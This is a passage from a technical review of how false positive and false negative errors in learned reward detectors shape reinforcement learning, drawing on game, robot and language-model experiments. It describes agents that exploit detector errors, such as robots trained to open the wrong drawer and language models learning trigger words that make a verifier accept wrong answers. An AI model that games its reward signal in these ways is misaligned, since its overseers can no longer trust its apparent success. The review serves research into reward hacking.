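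The failed run seems to contradict the injection test, where the simulated arm tolerated a very large false negative rate. One difference is that the injected false negatives were random, so a hand close to the target still received a positive reward some of the time. Under the exact-match reward, a near miss always counts as a failure. The network has to give a high value to one image and a low value to another that looks almost identical, which is difficult to learn and may make training unstable. Removing balancing also left the agent with fewer positive rewards, so it is unclear from this run whether the false negatives or the shortage of positive rewards did more damage.

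### Later tests of both errors

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) repeated the injection test in a different kind of system, a simulated two-armed robot in which a vision-language model issues short commands and a second model carries them out. A success detector determines when a command is complete and the first model should issue the next. The researchers corrupted the detector's outputs with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%, separately for each type of error.

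At an error rate of 10%, neither error reduced the robot's success rate, which rose slightly. At higher rates, false positives harmed performance drastically and false negatives moderately. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result, but the cause must be different, because neither model was learning from the detector's outputs. Hu and colleagues think false positives did harm by making the first model move on before the robot had finished.

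They also warn that their test may understate the harm from false negatives. The errors were random, so a detector that missed a success had a good chance of recognising it at the next check. If a real detector keeps making the same mistake, a command could continue long after the robot has completed it. The same caution applies to the random flips used in 2019.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports training runs in which a learned reward model made its own errors. In one long run, the policy's success rate rose and then collapsed as the reward model's precision dropped sharply while its false positive rate was high. In another, the reward model wrongly rewarded only 10% to 20% of failures, and about 80% of the attempts it labelled successful were, but its recall stayed low. The policy started with a success rate of about 50% and never improved, because many of its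 successful attempts earned no more reward than mediocre ones.

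## What happened when each error was injected into agents that follow instructions?

The robot arm in the 2019 test had one goal at a time. An agent with a list of instructions can earn a reward for each one, so a false positive can mislead it at every stage of a long task. Huang and colleagues tested this in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023), whose proof they later withdrew. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs, jumps and dodges enemies to collect keys and treasure. The game rarely gives a reward, so it is a common test of exploration.

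### Three rooms and three simulated detectors

Each agent trained in one of three rooms of the game, with instructions that Huang and colleagues took from players' forums. Room A2 has five instructions, which tell the agent to climb down a ladder and walk along a conveyor belt, jump to a rope and on to a platform, get past a rolling skull, grab a key, and return to the start to leave through a door on the left that opens only with the key. Room B3 also has five instructions and ends with a torch. Room A1, which Huang and colleagues consider the simplest, has three, which mostly tell the agent to wait for laser gates to switch off on its way to a gem.

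The agents learned with PPO, and most also received the RND exploration bonus. Each run lasted 20 million frames, and the researchers list ten random seeds. The game always gave a correct reward for reaching the room's goal, and the detector added rewards for following the instructions.

The simulated detectors read the agent's actions and positions from the game and compared them with stored examples of the right behaviour. An instruction such as "jump to the yellow rope" specifies both an action and a state, so an agent that gets only one right makes a partial match. The perfect detector gave a reward of 1 for a full match and nothing for a partial one, and it required the agent to follow the instructions in order. Another version also gave 0.5 for a partial match. The most lenient version rewarded full and partial matches in any order.

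With these amounts, partial matches always add up to less than full ones before discounting. At the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.5 now is worth more than a reward of 1 that arrives 70 steps later. An agent that can't collect both may therefore prefer a quick partial match to a later full one.

### Results by detector and by room

Huang and colleagues report two measures. The success rate is the share of training runs in which the agent reached the goal at all. The area under the learning curve adds up the agent's wins during training and divides them by the number of training episodes, so an agent that starts winning early scores higher. These are the averages over the three rooms:

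| Agent | Success rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0% | none |
| PPO with RND | 100% | 0.550 |
| PPO with RND and a perfect detector | 100% | 0.608 |
| PPO with RND, partial matches rewarded | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| PPO with RND, partial matches rewarded and order ignored | 16.7% | 0.051 |
| PPO with RND and a real learned detector | 16.7% | 0.069 |

With the partial-match detector, the agent scored a third as much as it did with no detector. Ignoring the order of the instructions lowered the score much further.

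The averages hide large differences between the rooms. Here each cell gives the area under the curve, followed by the success rate:

| Detector used with PPO and RND | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 (100%) | 0.633 (100%) | 0.817 (100%) |
| Perfect | 0.433 (100%) | 0.571 (100%) | 0.821 (100%) |
| Partial matches rewarded | 0.225 (50%) | 0.165 (70%) | 0.161 (100%) |
| Partial matches rewarded, order ignored | 0.152 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
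| Real learned detector | 0.174 (40%) | 0 (0%) | 0.033 (10%) |

In room B3, false positives delayed learning but did not prevent it. All the agents with the partial-match detector eventually reached the torch, but they scored about a fifth as much as agents without a detector.

In room A1, the same detector gave a slightly higher average score than no detector, even though half the runs never reached the gem. Those runs scored zero, so the other half must have averaged about 0.45, which matches the average with a perfect detector and is more than twice the average with none. Rewards for partial matches therefore either helped the agent about as much as correct rewards or kept it from the goal entirely. With only ten runs per room, it is hard to say how often each outcome would occur.

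In room A2, even the agent with a perfect detector learned a little more slowly than the agent with none. Movement maps show that the agent without a detector, which only explored, had found a shortcut by jumping straight from a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder as instructed. The perfect detector slowed learning because it correctly rewarded the agent for following instructions that described a slower route.

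### Where the agents got stuck

The movement maps also show what the agents learned from false positives. When the detector ignored order in room A2, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door". The door is near the start, and the key is at the end of a long and dangerous route. As in the corridor example, the agent skipped the long route. It went to the door without the key, couldn't leave, and failed in all ten runs.

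With the partial-match detector, agents often went to dead ends, including places where they fell off a cliff. Losing a life didn't end the episode, so a fall may have done the agent little harm. The detector wrongly matched the same behaviour to the same instruction in every episode, so training could reinforce that behaviour each time.

The real detector was a classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on 5,000 labelled clips from the game. To teach it to distinguish similar instructions, they replaced nouns and verbs in correct instructions and used the results as negative examples. Agents trained with it still reached the goal in only five of 30 runs. In room A2, they moved much like agents trained with the partial-match detector, which suggests that the real detector also rewarded partial matches. But a learned detector can also miss successes, so these results don't measure the harm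 from false positives alone.

*CriticHack* isolates the effect better in its robot tests, where acting on the wrong object is the same kind of partial match. On a drawer task, training with rewards from ROBOMETER produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training with correct rewards. The task, layout and learning algorithm were the same, so the learned reward caused the difference. A second learned detector had a similar effect in all three of its training runs. The robots' success rates also rose, unlike those of most agents in Montezuma's Revenge. One likely reason is that the robots had already learned from demonstrations or other supervised examples and did not have to discover the task through reward.

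None of the detectors in the 2023 simulation were designed to miss successes. In the closest test, Huang and colleagues left intermediate steps out of the instructions. Learning did not slow significantly, so the agents could do without some correct guidance. However, leaving out a step differs from missing a success, because the detector still recognises everything that the instructions ask for.

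### A direct comparison of the two errors

Missed successes had been a leading explanation for why agents trained with learned detectors failed. An earlier study of language-guided exploration attributed a failed training run to a detector that missed 11% of successes on average. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, set out to show that false positives were the bigger problem. They later revised the paper under the title *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*.

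They compared the errors with an "oracle" version of Pixl2R, a detector that normally judges whether the current video frame shows the goal. The oracle version took its verdicts from the game's true state, and the researchers then corrupted them in one of two ways:

- In the false negative condition, the detector rewarded only real subgoals, but the researchers removed x% of the rewarded states.
- In the false positive condition, the detector rewarded every real subgoal and also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at other locations, which covered x% of the map.

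They present the outcome as a graph, in which false negatives harmed the agent's performance less than false positives.

This test improves on the 2023 runs because it injects both errors into the same detector. Its false positives are also mild. Each false reward is small, and the agent can't collect the same one repeatedly by standing still, as it could in the most harmful corridor case. If these rewards still do more damage than missed subgoals, the result seems to support the asymmetry strongly, though how strongly depends on whether x% means the same thing in both conditions.

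The revised paper also reprints six rows of results from 2023 as further evidence, but these are the same runs and count only once. The two papers describe them differently. In the revised paper, the false positive detector gives a small reward whenever the agent comes within a set distance of a target, and the results average five runs per room instead of ten. Ten seems more likely, because the reported 16.7% matches five of 30 runs across the three rooms, while no whole number of runs out of 15 gives that percentage.

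### Equal percentages are not equal numbers of errors

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 states, ten of which are successes. If it misjudges 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures, it misses one success and rewards 99 failures. Only nine of the 108 states it rewards are successes, a precision of 8.3%. A test that compares a 10% false positive rate with a 10% false negative rate therefore compares 99 false positives with one false negative.

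The 2024 test has this problem. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals, each worth 1. Removing 10% of the subgoals takes away one reward. Adding false rewards to 10% of the other locations creates 99 of them, each worth 0.1. Together they are worth 9.9, almost as much as all ten subgoals. An agent wandering over the map would come across a false reward at about every tenth new location. The smaller size of the false rewards only partly offsets their greater number.

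In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held also set error rates, so the numbers of false positives and false negatives depended on how often the arm succeeded. Goal relabelling probably brought the two numbers closer together, because it raises the share of successes in the training data. If 30 of every 100 training steps were successes, error rates of 10% would give seven false positives and three false negatives. An arm that has learned to reach its target and stay there may encounter more false negatives than false positives.

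Equal rates are a fair match in one respect. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, give a formula for the average reward when errors are random and the detector judges each episode once. With FNR for the false negative rate, it is

average reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) · r

where r is 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure. The average difference in reward between success and failure is 1 − FPR − FNR. An error rate of 10% reduces this difference to 0.9, whichever error it is.

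However, the agent has to detect that difference from a limited number of episodes, which is much harder with false positives than with false negatives when successes are rare. Suppose one behaviour succeeds 1% of the time and another never succeeds. If the detector misses 10% of successes and never rewards a failure, the first behaviour earns its first reward after about 111 episodes on average, and the second never earns any. If the detector instead rewards 10% of failures and misses no successes, the two behaviours earn an average of 0.109 and 0.100 per episode. The agent would need to try each about 9,000 times before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

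This would explain why random false positives could do so much harm in 2019 without drawing the arm to any particular place. It would also mean that the harm depends on the base rate. For an agent choosing between success rates of 99% and 100%, the same calculation gives the opposite result: with false positives, the first informative verdict takes about 111 episodes, while with false negatives, the agent needs about 9,000 trials of each behaviour.

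### Does having no detector count as missing every success?

Huang and colleagues also draw a conclusion about false negatives from the reprinted runs. A detector that misses every success never gives a reward, so they treat PPO with RND and no detector as the extreme case of false negatives. The agent without a detector scored 0.550, compared with 0.183 for the agent whose detector rewarded partial matches.

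The two situations are the same for the agent as long as the detector controls only the reward. But we can conclude little about false negatives in general from this comparison, because the RND bonus was enough to reach the goal in every run, so losing the detector's rewards could do little harm.

Without RND, PPO with a perfect detector reached the goal of room A2 in every run and scored 0.287, while PPO with no detector always failed. A detector that missed every success would therefore have lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. The reprinted table lists the 0.287 beside averages over three rooms, although it comes from room A2 alone. Huang and colleagues expected false positives to do even more damage without RND, but they report no run with false positives and PPO alone.

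The results in Room A1 also only partly support the paper's conclusion. Even with RND, removing the perfect detector lowered the score from 0.433 to 0.201, while rewarding partial matches lowered it to 0.225. Missing everything was therefore slightly worse for the score, but the success rate was lower with false positives, where only half of the runs reached the goal.

The game's own reward also protected these agents, because they still received a correct reward for completing the room, however many instructions the detector missed. Learned detectors are most needed where the agent has no other signal of success. There, a detector that always missed the final goal would leave the agent with no incentive to reach it.

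### A test that matches the errors

A fairer experiment could use the same map of 1,000 locations and ten subgoals. The following table shows three ways to compare the errors when the detector misses one subgoal:

| What the experimenter keeps equal | False rewards to add | Reward lost from the missed subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 10%, with small false rewards | 99 rewards of 0.1, or 9.9 in total | 1 |
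| Total reward | 10 rewards of 0.1, or 1 in total | 1 |
| Number and size of errors | 1 reward of 1 | 1 |

The last row would test whether a single false reward does more harm than a single missing one. Comparing it with the middle row would show whether it matters that the false reward is concentrated in one place. Neither row specifies where the errors occur, which can matter a lot, as it did in the corridor. To control for this, the experimenter could place each false reward as far from the previous subgoal as the missed subgoal is, and repeat the test with many layouts.

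Both errors should also recur in the same way, as in the 2024 test, where both were fixed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a fixed false negative in software tasks, where some tests reject correct code because an error message isn't worded exactly as in the original project. An agent that submits the same code again gets the same verdict.

The experiment would need runs with and without an exploration bonus, and at least some runs with no second source of correct reward. It should test both an agent that is just starting to learn and one that already succeeds half the time. The experimenter would also need to count how often each agent encounters the errors, because these counts can diverge during training. An agent that learns to seek out one false reward collects it in every episode, while an agent that gives up on a subgoal the detector misses rarely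 encounters that error again.

Even if the two errors were equally harmful when matched in this way, false positives could still be the larger practical problem. Real detectors judge far more failures than successes early in training, so they have more chances to produce false positives than false negatives. The forecast would be different for an agent that starts out competent.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

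No experiment from these two years appears to have trained a game, robot or web agent while injecting each error separately into its goal detector. Hu and colleagues injected both errors in their robot study, but into a system that was already trained. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) did train control policies with both kinds of error, but the errors were in an emergency-stop signal, which marks unacceptable behaviour, not success. Even without errors, such a signal can leave the task undone. In one of their examples, a simulated lander receives a stop whenever it descends too fast near the ground, and an agent that only tries to avoid stops learns to stay away from the ground.

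For computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop software through clicks and typing, Sumyk and Kosovan worked with a real detector's errors. A vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had completed its task. They estimated both error rates on separate tasks and replaced each verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (v − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

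If both error rates are 10%, the corrected reward is 1.125 for a verdict of success and −0.125 for a verdict of failure. Over three sets of tasks, agents trained with the corrected reward succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often on average than agents trained with the raw verdicts. Sumyk and Kosovan also consider false positives more harmful, but they corrected both errors at once, so their experiment doesn't test this. The correction gives every verdict of success the same reward and every verdict of failure the same penalty, so it can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

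Closer matches exist for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained models to write Python programs and flipped correct and incorrect verdicts at separate rates. It combines the two rates into J = 1 − FPR − FNR, the difference from the formula above. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, the models learned more slowly or reached lower scores when J was positive, learned nothing when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative.

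The review also gives scores for two detectors with the same J of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. Mostly false positives therefore lowered the score by 6.2 points and mostly false negatives by 4.8. This difference is far smaller than the one in Montezuma's Revenge. The errors were random, and a language model that already writes some correct programs has a higher base rate of success than an untrained game agent, so the calculation with 111 and 9,000 episodes would also give a smaller difference here.

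*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found a larger asymmetry. Errors that were mostly false positives did much more harm than errors that were mostly false negatives, even when the total amount of error in the rewards was the same. These experiments come closest to the matched test described above, but they used language models as agents and did not match where each error occurred.

Another experiment in the same paper compares the two errors less evenly. A language model answered arithmetic questions and received a reward when its answer matched the one it gave most often. The researchers then used the true answers to correct some of the mistaken rewards. Correcting every false negative helped less than correcting only some of the false positives, but it may also have removed fewer errors. When the most common answer is wrong, more of the model's answers match it than are correct,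 so this rule produces more false positives than false negatives.

Error rates that are carefully matched at the start of training may not stay matched. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested detectors that accepted wrong numerical answers if they were close enough to the right one. One detector accepted answers that were too high or too low, and another accepted errors in only one direction, so its range was half as wide. The one-sided detector started with a lower false positive rate but led to worse results, probably because it steadily pushed the model towards errors in that direction. With both detectors, the false positive rate rose close to 100% as the model learned which wrong answers earned a reward.

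## Does it matter whether the agent can reach the false positives reliably?

A false positive rate can climb towards 100% during training only if the agent can repeat the behaviour that triggers the error and be rewarded again. Suppose a robot hand's failures are spread equally across 50 wrong positions, and the detector rewards 2% of them. If the errors are random, a hand that stays in any wrong position for 50 steps collects one false reward on average. If the detector rewards only one of the wrong positions, but always rewards that one, a hand that stays in it for 50 steps collects 50 false rewards. Both detectors would have the same false positive rate on recorded failures, but only the second gives the agent a wrong position that it can learn to seek.

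### Random errors preserve the order of policies

With random errors, a failure earns FPR on average and a success earns 1 − FNR, so the two differ by J = 1 − FPR − FNR, as in the average-reward formula given earlier. If the detector judges every step of an episode that lasts T steps, these averages add up to

expected return = FPR · (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) + (1 − FPR − FNR) · true return

The term that contains only FPR is the same for every policy, because every episode has T steps. The other term is the true return multiplied by J. As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, J is positive, and the policy with the higher true return also has the higher expected return.

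For example, suppose episodes last 50 steps without discounting, and the detector has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%. An agent that spends 30 steps at the goal has an expected return of 25, one that spends 10 steps there has 15, and one that never gets there has 10. The differences between these returns are half what they would be with a perfect detector, but the ranking is the same.

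Wang, Liu and Li (2018) give the standard treatment of such errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They tabulate the probability of each observed reward for each true reward in a confusion matrix. (Their e₊ is the false negative rate and e₋ the false positive rate.) They then replace each observed reward with a corrected one that equals the true reward on average. For rewards of 0 and 1, this is the correction that Sumyk and Kosovan later used for computer-use agents.

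Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state, converges to the correct estimates with these corrected rewards. The errors multiply the upper limit on the number of samples Q-learning needs by about 1/J². This factor is 1.6 when both error rates are 10%, 6.25 when they are 30%, and 100 when they are 45%. Random errors therefore slow learning, and the delay grows steeply as J approaches zero.

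The ranking of policies is guaranteed to stay the same only if episodes have a fixed length. Otherwise a policy can change its return by making episodes longer or shorter, for instance when a signalled success ends the episode. Wang and colleagues tested corrupted rewards in CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, receives +1 at every step, and ends the episode early if the pole falls. They changed 70% of the rewards to −1, which made the average reward −0.4 per step, so the agent could maximize its return by letting the pole fall early. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, scored 17 out of a possible 200 with these rewards and 186 with corrected ones.

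The argument also needs a reward with only two levels. Suppose a detector can give 0, 0.5 or 1, and a near miss should get 0.5. If the detector gives near misses a 1 in 90% of cases, but gives real successes a 1 in only 60% and a 0 in the rest, near misses earn more on average, even though every error is random. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends Wang and colleagues' model to continuous rewards and notes that errors in this wider class can change which policy is best. This problem can affect graded similarity scores but not yes-or-no verdicts.

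### Why random false positives still hurt the robot arm

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, false positives did far more damage than false negatives, even though the errors were random flips that gave the arm no false goal it could reliably return to. Lin and colleagues don't analyse the noise that the flips add, but a short derivation from their reward values suggests that it was a large part of the reason.

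The arm received +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If the detector mislabels failures as successes with probability p, the average reward for a failure rises to −1 + 2p, and a success still earns 1. If it instead mislabels successes as failures with probability p, the average reward for a success falls to 1 − 2p, and a failure still earns −1. In both cases, the gap between the two average rewards is 2(1 − p), so the two errors weaken the average signal equally.

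The noise is different. A reward that is 2 higher or lower than it should be with probability p has a variance of 4p(1 − p). False positives add this variance at every step where the hand is not at the goal, and false negatives add it only where the hand is at the goal. With p = 0.3, the variance is 0.84 per affected step, which gives the following totals for a 50-step episode:

| Steps at the goal | Variance added by false positives | Variance added by false negatives |
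|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 45 | 4.2 | 37.8 |

Suppose the algorithm has to distinguish a policy that spends one step per episode at the goal from a policy that never gets there. The expected difference in return is 1.4 with either type of error. The algorithm would need about 170 episodes of each policy with false positives, but only two with false negatives, before this difference was twice its standard error. For an arm that already spends most of each episode at the goal, false negatives would require more episodes than false positives.

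The actual difference was probably smaller than 170 to 2. DDPG learns from individual steps rather than episode totals, and its network averages over similar positions. Goal relabelling also narrowed the gap by adding successes to the training data.

Other features of DDPG could widen the gap again. Because it favours actions with high estimated values, it is sensitive to errors that make a bad action look good, which false negatives never do. If the arm tries 100 different failing actions once each and the false positive rate is 10%, about ten of them earn +1. If the flip happens when a step enters the replay buffer, the algorithm trains on the same wrong reward each time it reuses that step, so a random error acts like a fixed one until the step leaves the buffer.

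An experimenter could test the noise explanation by running the simulated detector ten times independently on each step and averaging the results. This would leave the expected reward unchanged and cut the added variance to a tenth. If noise caused the asymmetry, most of the asymmetry should disappear.

### How training changes the frequency of fixed errors

Averaging doesn't correct a fixed error, because the detector gives the same wrong verdict all ten times. One of the methods that Wang and colleagues propose for unknown error rates has the same problem. Their algorithm treats the most common verdict for each state and action as the truth and estimates the error rate from how often the other verdicts differ from it. With fixed errors, the verdicts for a given state and action never differ, so the algorithm estimates an error rate of zero and corrects nothing.

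Training also changes how often fixed errors occur. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds in 5% of episodes, triggers a fixed false positive in another 5%, and fails without a reward in the other 90%. If a round of training makes each rewarded behaviour ten times as likely relative to the unrewarded ones, the proportions change from 5 : 5 : 90 to 50 : 50 : 90, so real successes and false positives each rise to 26% of episodes. The detector has not changed, but its false positive rate has risen from 5% to 36% because a much larger share of the agent's failures are now the kind it rewards.

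If the detector instead has no false positives but always misses half of the ways to succeed, the agent starts with 2.5% recognised successes, 2.5% missed ones and 95% failures. The same round of training changes these proportions to 25 : 2.5 : 95. The success rate reaches 22%, compared with 34% under a perfect detector. The false negative rate falls from 50% to 9% because the agent mostly learns the successes that earn a reward. With further rounds, this agent approaches 100% success, while the agent with the false positive approaches 50%.

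*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies fixed errors in general. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts the false reward.

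No agent can solve this problem without some assumption about the errors. The proof pairs every task with a second one in which the good and bad states are swapped, and chooses errors that make the two tasks look identical to the agent. The agent behaves the same way in both, so it must do badly in at least one. Its worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss any agent could have.

A second theorem shows that a few wrong rewards can cause a large loss, even when most rewards are correct and high rewards are plentiful. Suppose an agent can move to any of 100 states and stay there, and the observed rewards are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The agent settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. In the worst case, that state's true reward is 0.01, and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1, so the agent gets 0.99 less per step than it could.

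We can compare the two errors in this example by removing one at a time. If the underestimated state really were worth 0.01, the best alternative would be worth 0.99 and the agent would still lose 0.98 per step. If instead the overestimated state really were worth 1, the agent would lose nothing. Almost all the damage therefore comes from the false high reward. The theorem assumes that the agent can go to any state and stay there, so this false positive is as easy to reach as possible.

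Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One goal tile gave a correct reward of 0.9, one false tile showed a reward of 1 every time the agent reached it but was worth nothing, and the others gave 0.1. Over 100 runs of a million steps, a Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 per step but earned a true reward of only 0.009. Having four goal tiles instead of one made no difference.

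They also tested an agent that explores the grid and then chooses at random among tiles whose reward meets a threshold. Depending on the threshold, its average true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38 with one goal tile, and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four. Choosing at random works when genuine high rewards outnumber false ones, but an instruction-following agent may have only one way to succeed and many near misses that the detector accepts.

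### Robots that learned to open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack*, published in October 2026, measured how much more often a robot reaches a fixed false positive as it trains on a real learned detector. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the drawer above it was already partly open. Before reinforcement learning, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open, so it already reached the false positive in about one attempt in seven.

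The researchers then trained the policy with PPO, using 5,040 episodes per run. Some runs used ROBOMETER's estimate of the probability of success as the reward, and others used a second visual reward model, RoboReward-8B. For comparison, they also trained with the true completion, which the simulator calculates from how far the middle drawer has opened. They tested each final policy on the same 512 starting conditions. They also ran some of the policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each kind of reward:

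| Reward used in training | Simulated runs | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | 5 | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| ROBOMETER | 5 | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |

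Only true completion raised success while leaving wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 percentage points in all five ROBOMETER runs, while the changes with true completion ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. Three more runs with each of these two rewards showed the same pattern. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that the detector was working.

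The usual accuracy test would also have been reassuring. For the starting policy, a randomly chosen success had a higher ROBOMETER score than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. In a related set of attempts, the success threshold that ROBOMETER's developers recommend for training accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

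The average ROBOMETER score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. *CriticHack* explains the results with a more exact version of the reweighting described above, in which training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With light training, an outcome becomes more common if it has a higher average reward than the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures met this condition, even though they scored slightly lower than successes on average, because they mostly replaced failures with very low scores.

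With stronger optimisation, false positives can replace successes as well. In another version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers, from which the policy generated its movements, so it could settle on the sequences that scored highest. In one run, training on ROBOMETER reduced successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and increased wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54. Training on the true outcome produced 54 successes and one wrong-drawer failure.

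A stacking task shows that the same detector can be harmful or harmless depending on which behaviours the agent can choose between. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a block and ignore a cube of a slightly different red. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, not its colour, and ROBOMETER gave higher scores to cubes from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When the wrong cube was in the favoured position, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training reduced wrong-cube stacks from 18% to zero and raised success to over 80%. They had predicted both results from the starting policy's attempts alone.

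They also tested whether the false reward was the cause. After each simulated attempt, they returned any object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, made new images of the scene, and had ROBOMETER score them. Pulling the upper drawer then earned little reward, and after three training runs the wrong-drawer rate was 16.0%, about the same as with true completion, while success reached 31.3%. When they made new images without returning any objects, wrong-object failures still increased. This is strong evidence that the robots learned the wrong behaviour because ROBOMETER rewarded it.

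Because the false positives were within these robots' reach from the start, the experiments don't show how often an untrained agent would find one.

### Fixed false positives that the agent can't use

A consistent false positive may do little harm if the agent can't trigger it at will. *Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 review of language models trained with automatic verifiers, concludes from 58 studies that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce what triggers the error. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while false positives that models could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse.

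The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic tasks in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where the researchers chose which trigger would make the verifier accept a wrong answer. With an error-free verifier, the trained model answered 85.6% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 0.6% when the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and 64.3% when it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly". The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger before training and on how much more reward the trigger brought than the model's other answers. A trigger that worked only half the time brought too little extra reward for the model to adopt it. For a false positive to cause this damage, then, the agent must be able to produce the behaviour and the detector must reward it often enough to beat the alternatives.

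*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides a natural example of fixed errors that did not spread. It trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing test suites that were too weak to catch some mistakes. Nearly half of the extra reward from these weak suites went to programs with real bugs, but the share of false positives did not grow during training. One likely reason is that these errors were specific to particular tasks. A model can learn to write "python" in every answer, but it can't choose which programming task it receives, and another suite may catch a bug that the first one missed.

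## How does exploration change the balance?

An agent can learn to use a false positive only after finding it, and it can learn to prefer the true goal only after finding that too. Exploration affects which it finds first and whether it later finds the other.

### Which reward comes first

In the corridor, the agent starts two steps from the false positive and ten steps from the goal. Suppose it steps left or right at random, and let p(x) be the probability that it reaches the false positive first from cell x. Both steps are equally likely, so p(x) is the average of p in the two neighbouring cells, which means p falls by the same amount with each step toward the goal. It is 1 at the false positive and 0 at the goal, 12 steps away, so it falls by 1/12 per step and equals 10/12 at the start. In general, if the false positive is d steps away on one side and the goal is g steps away on the other,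 the probability of reaching the false positive first is g/(g + d).

The probability that the agent's first reward is false doesn't depend on the sizes of the two rewards, but missed successes raise it further. If the episode ends at either place and the detector misses nine in ten successes at random, the probability is 50/51, or about 98%.

### How an early reward narrows the search

Early false rewards make the agent more likely to step left, which makes the goal harder to find. Suppose training has lowered the probability of stepping right from 50% to 40% in every cell. The chance of reaching the goal before the false positive then drops from one in six to about one in 100. At 30%, it is about one in 5,900. Even if the episode never ended and the corridor had no left end, an agent that steps right 40% of the time would have only a 1.7% chance of ever reaching the goal.

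This can happen even with the one-off false reward of 0.1 at γ = 0.9, which the best policy ignores. The agent has to reach the goal before it can learn that the goal gives more reward.

Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO, can get stuck in this way even when they know every action's average reward exactly. In the simplest version, the algorithm keeps a number for each action, its preference, and converts the preferences into probabilities. Each update is

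change in preference for a = η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where η is the step size, π(a) is the action's current probability, r(a) is its average reward and r̄ is the average reward over all the agent's choices. Because of the factor π(a), the preference for a rare action changes slowly, however good the action is.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. We can think of these as the true goal, a false positive and everything else. If the agent starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, its average reward is 0.149. The first update raises the preference for the false positive by 0.038η, where η is the learning rate, and the preference for the goal by only 0.009η. The agent then concentrates on the false positive, and *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner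 Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports that it needs over 7,000 updates to escape. If the agent instead starts with 5% on the goal and 1% on the false positive, it is close to the best policy after about 100 updates.

Bad alternatives make it harder for the agent to stop choosing a false positive. Once the agent nearly always chooses it, occasional worse choices pull the average reward below the false positive's 0.9. The false positive's reward is then above average, so the agent's preference for it keeps growing.

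Mei and colleagues prove that the algorithm still reaches the best policy eventually. Their upper bound on the remaining loss is proportional to 1/(c²t), where t is the number of updates and c is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. If c is 1/100 instead of 1/3, the bound is about 1,100 times higher. The delay can be extreme in tasks with many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the preference for the best action keeps falling through a long early stage of training.

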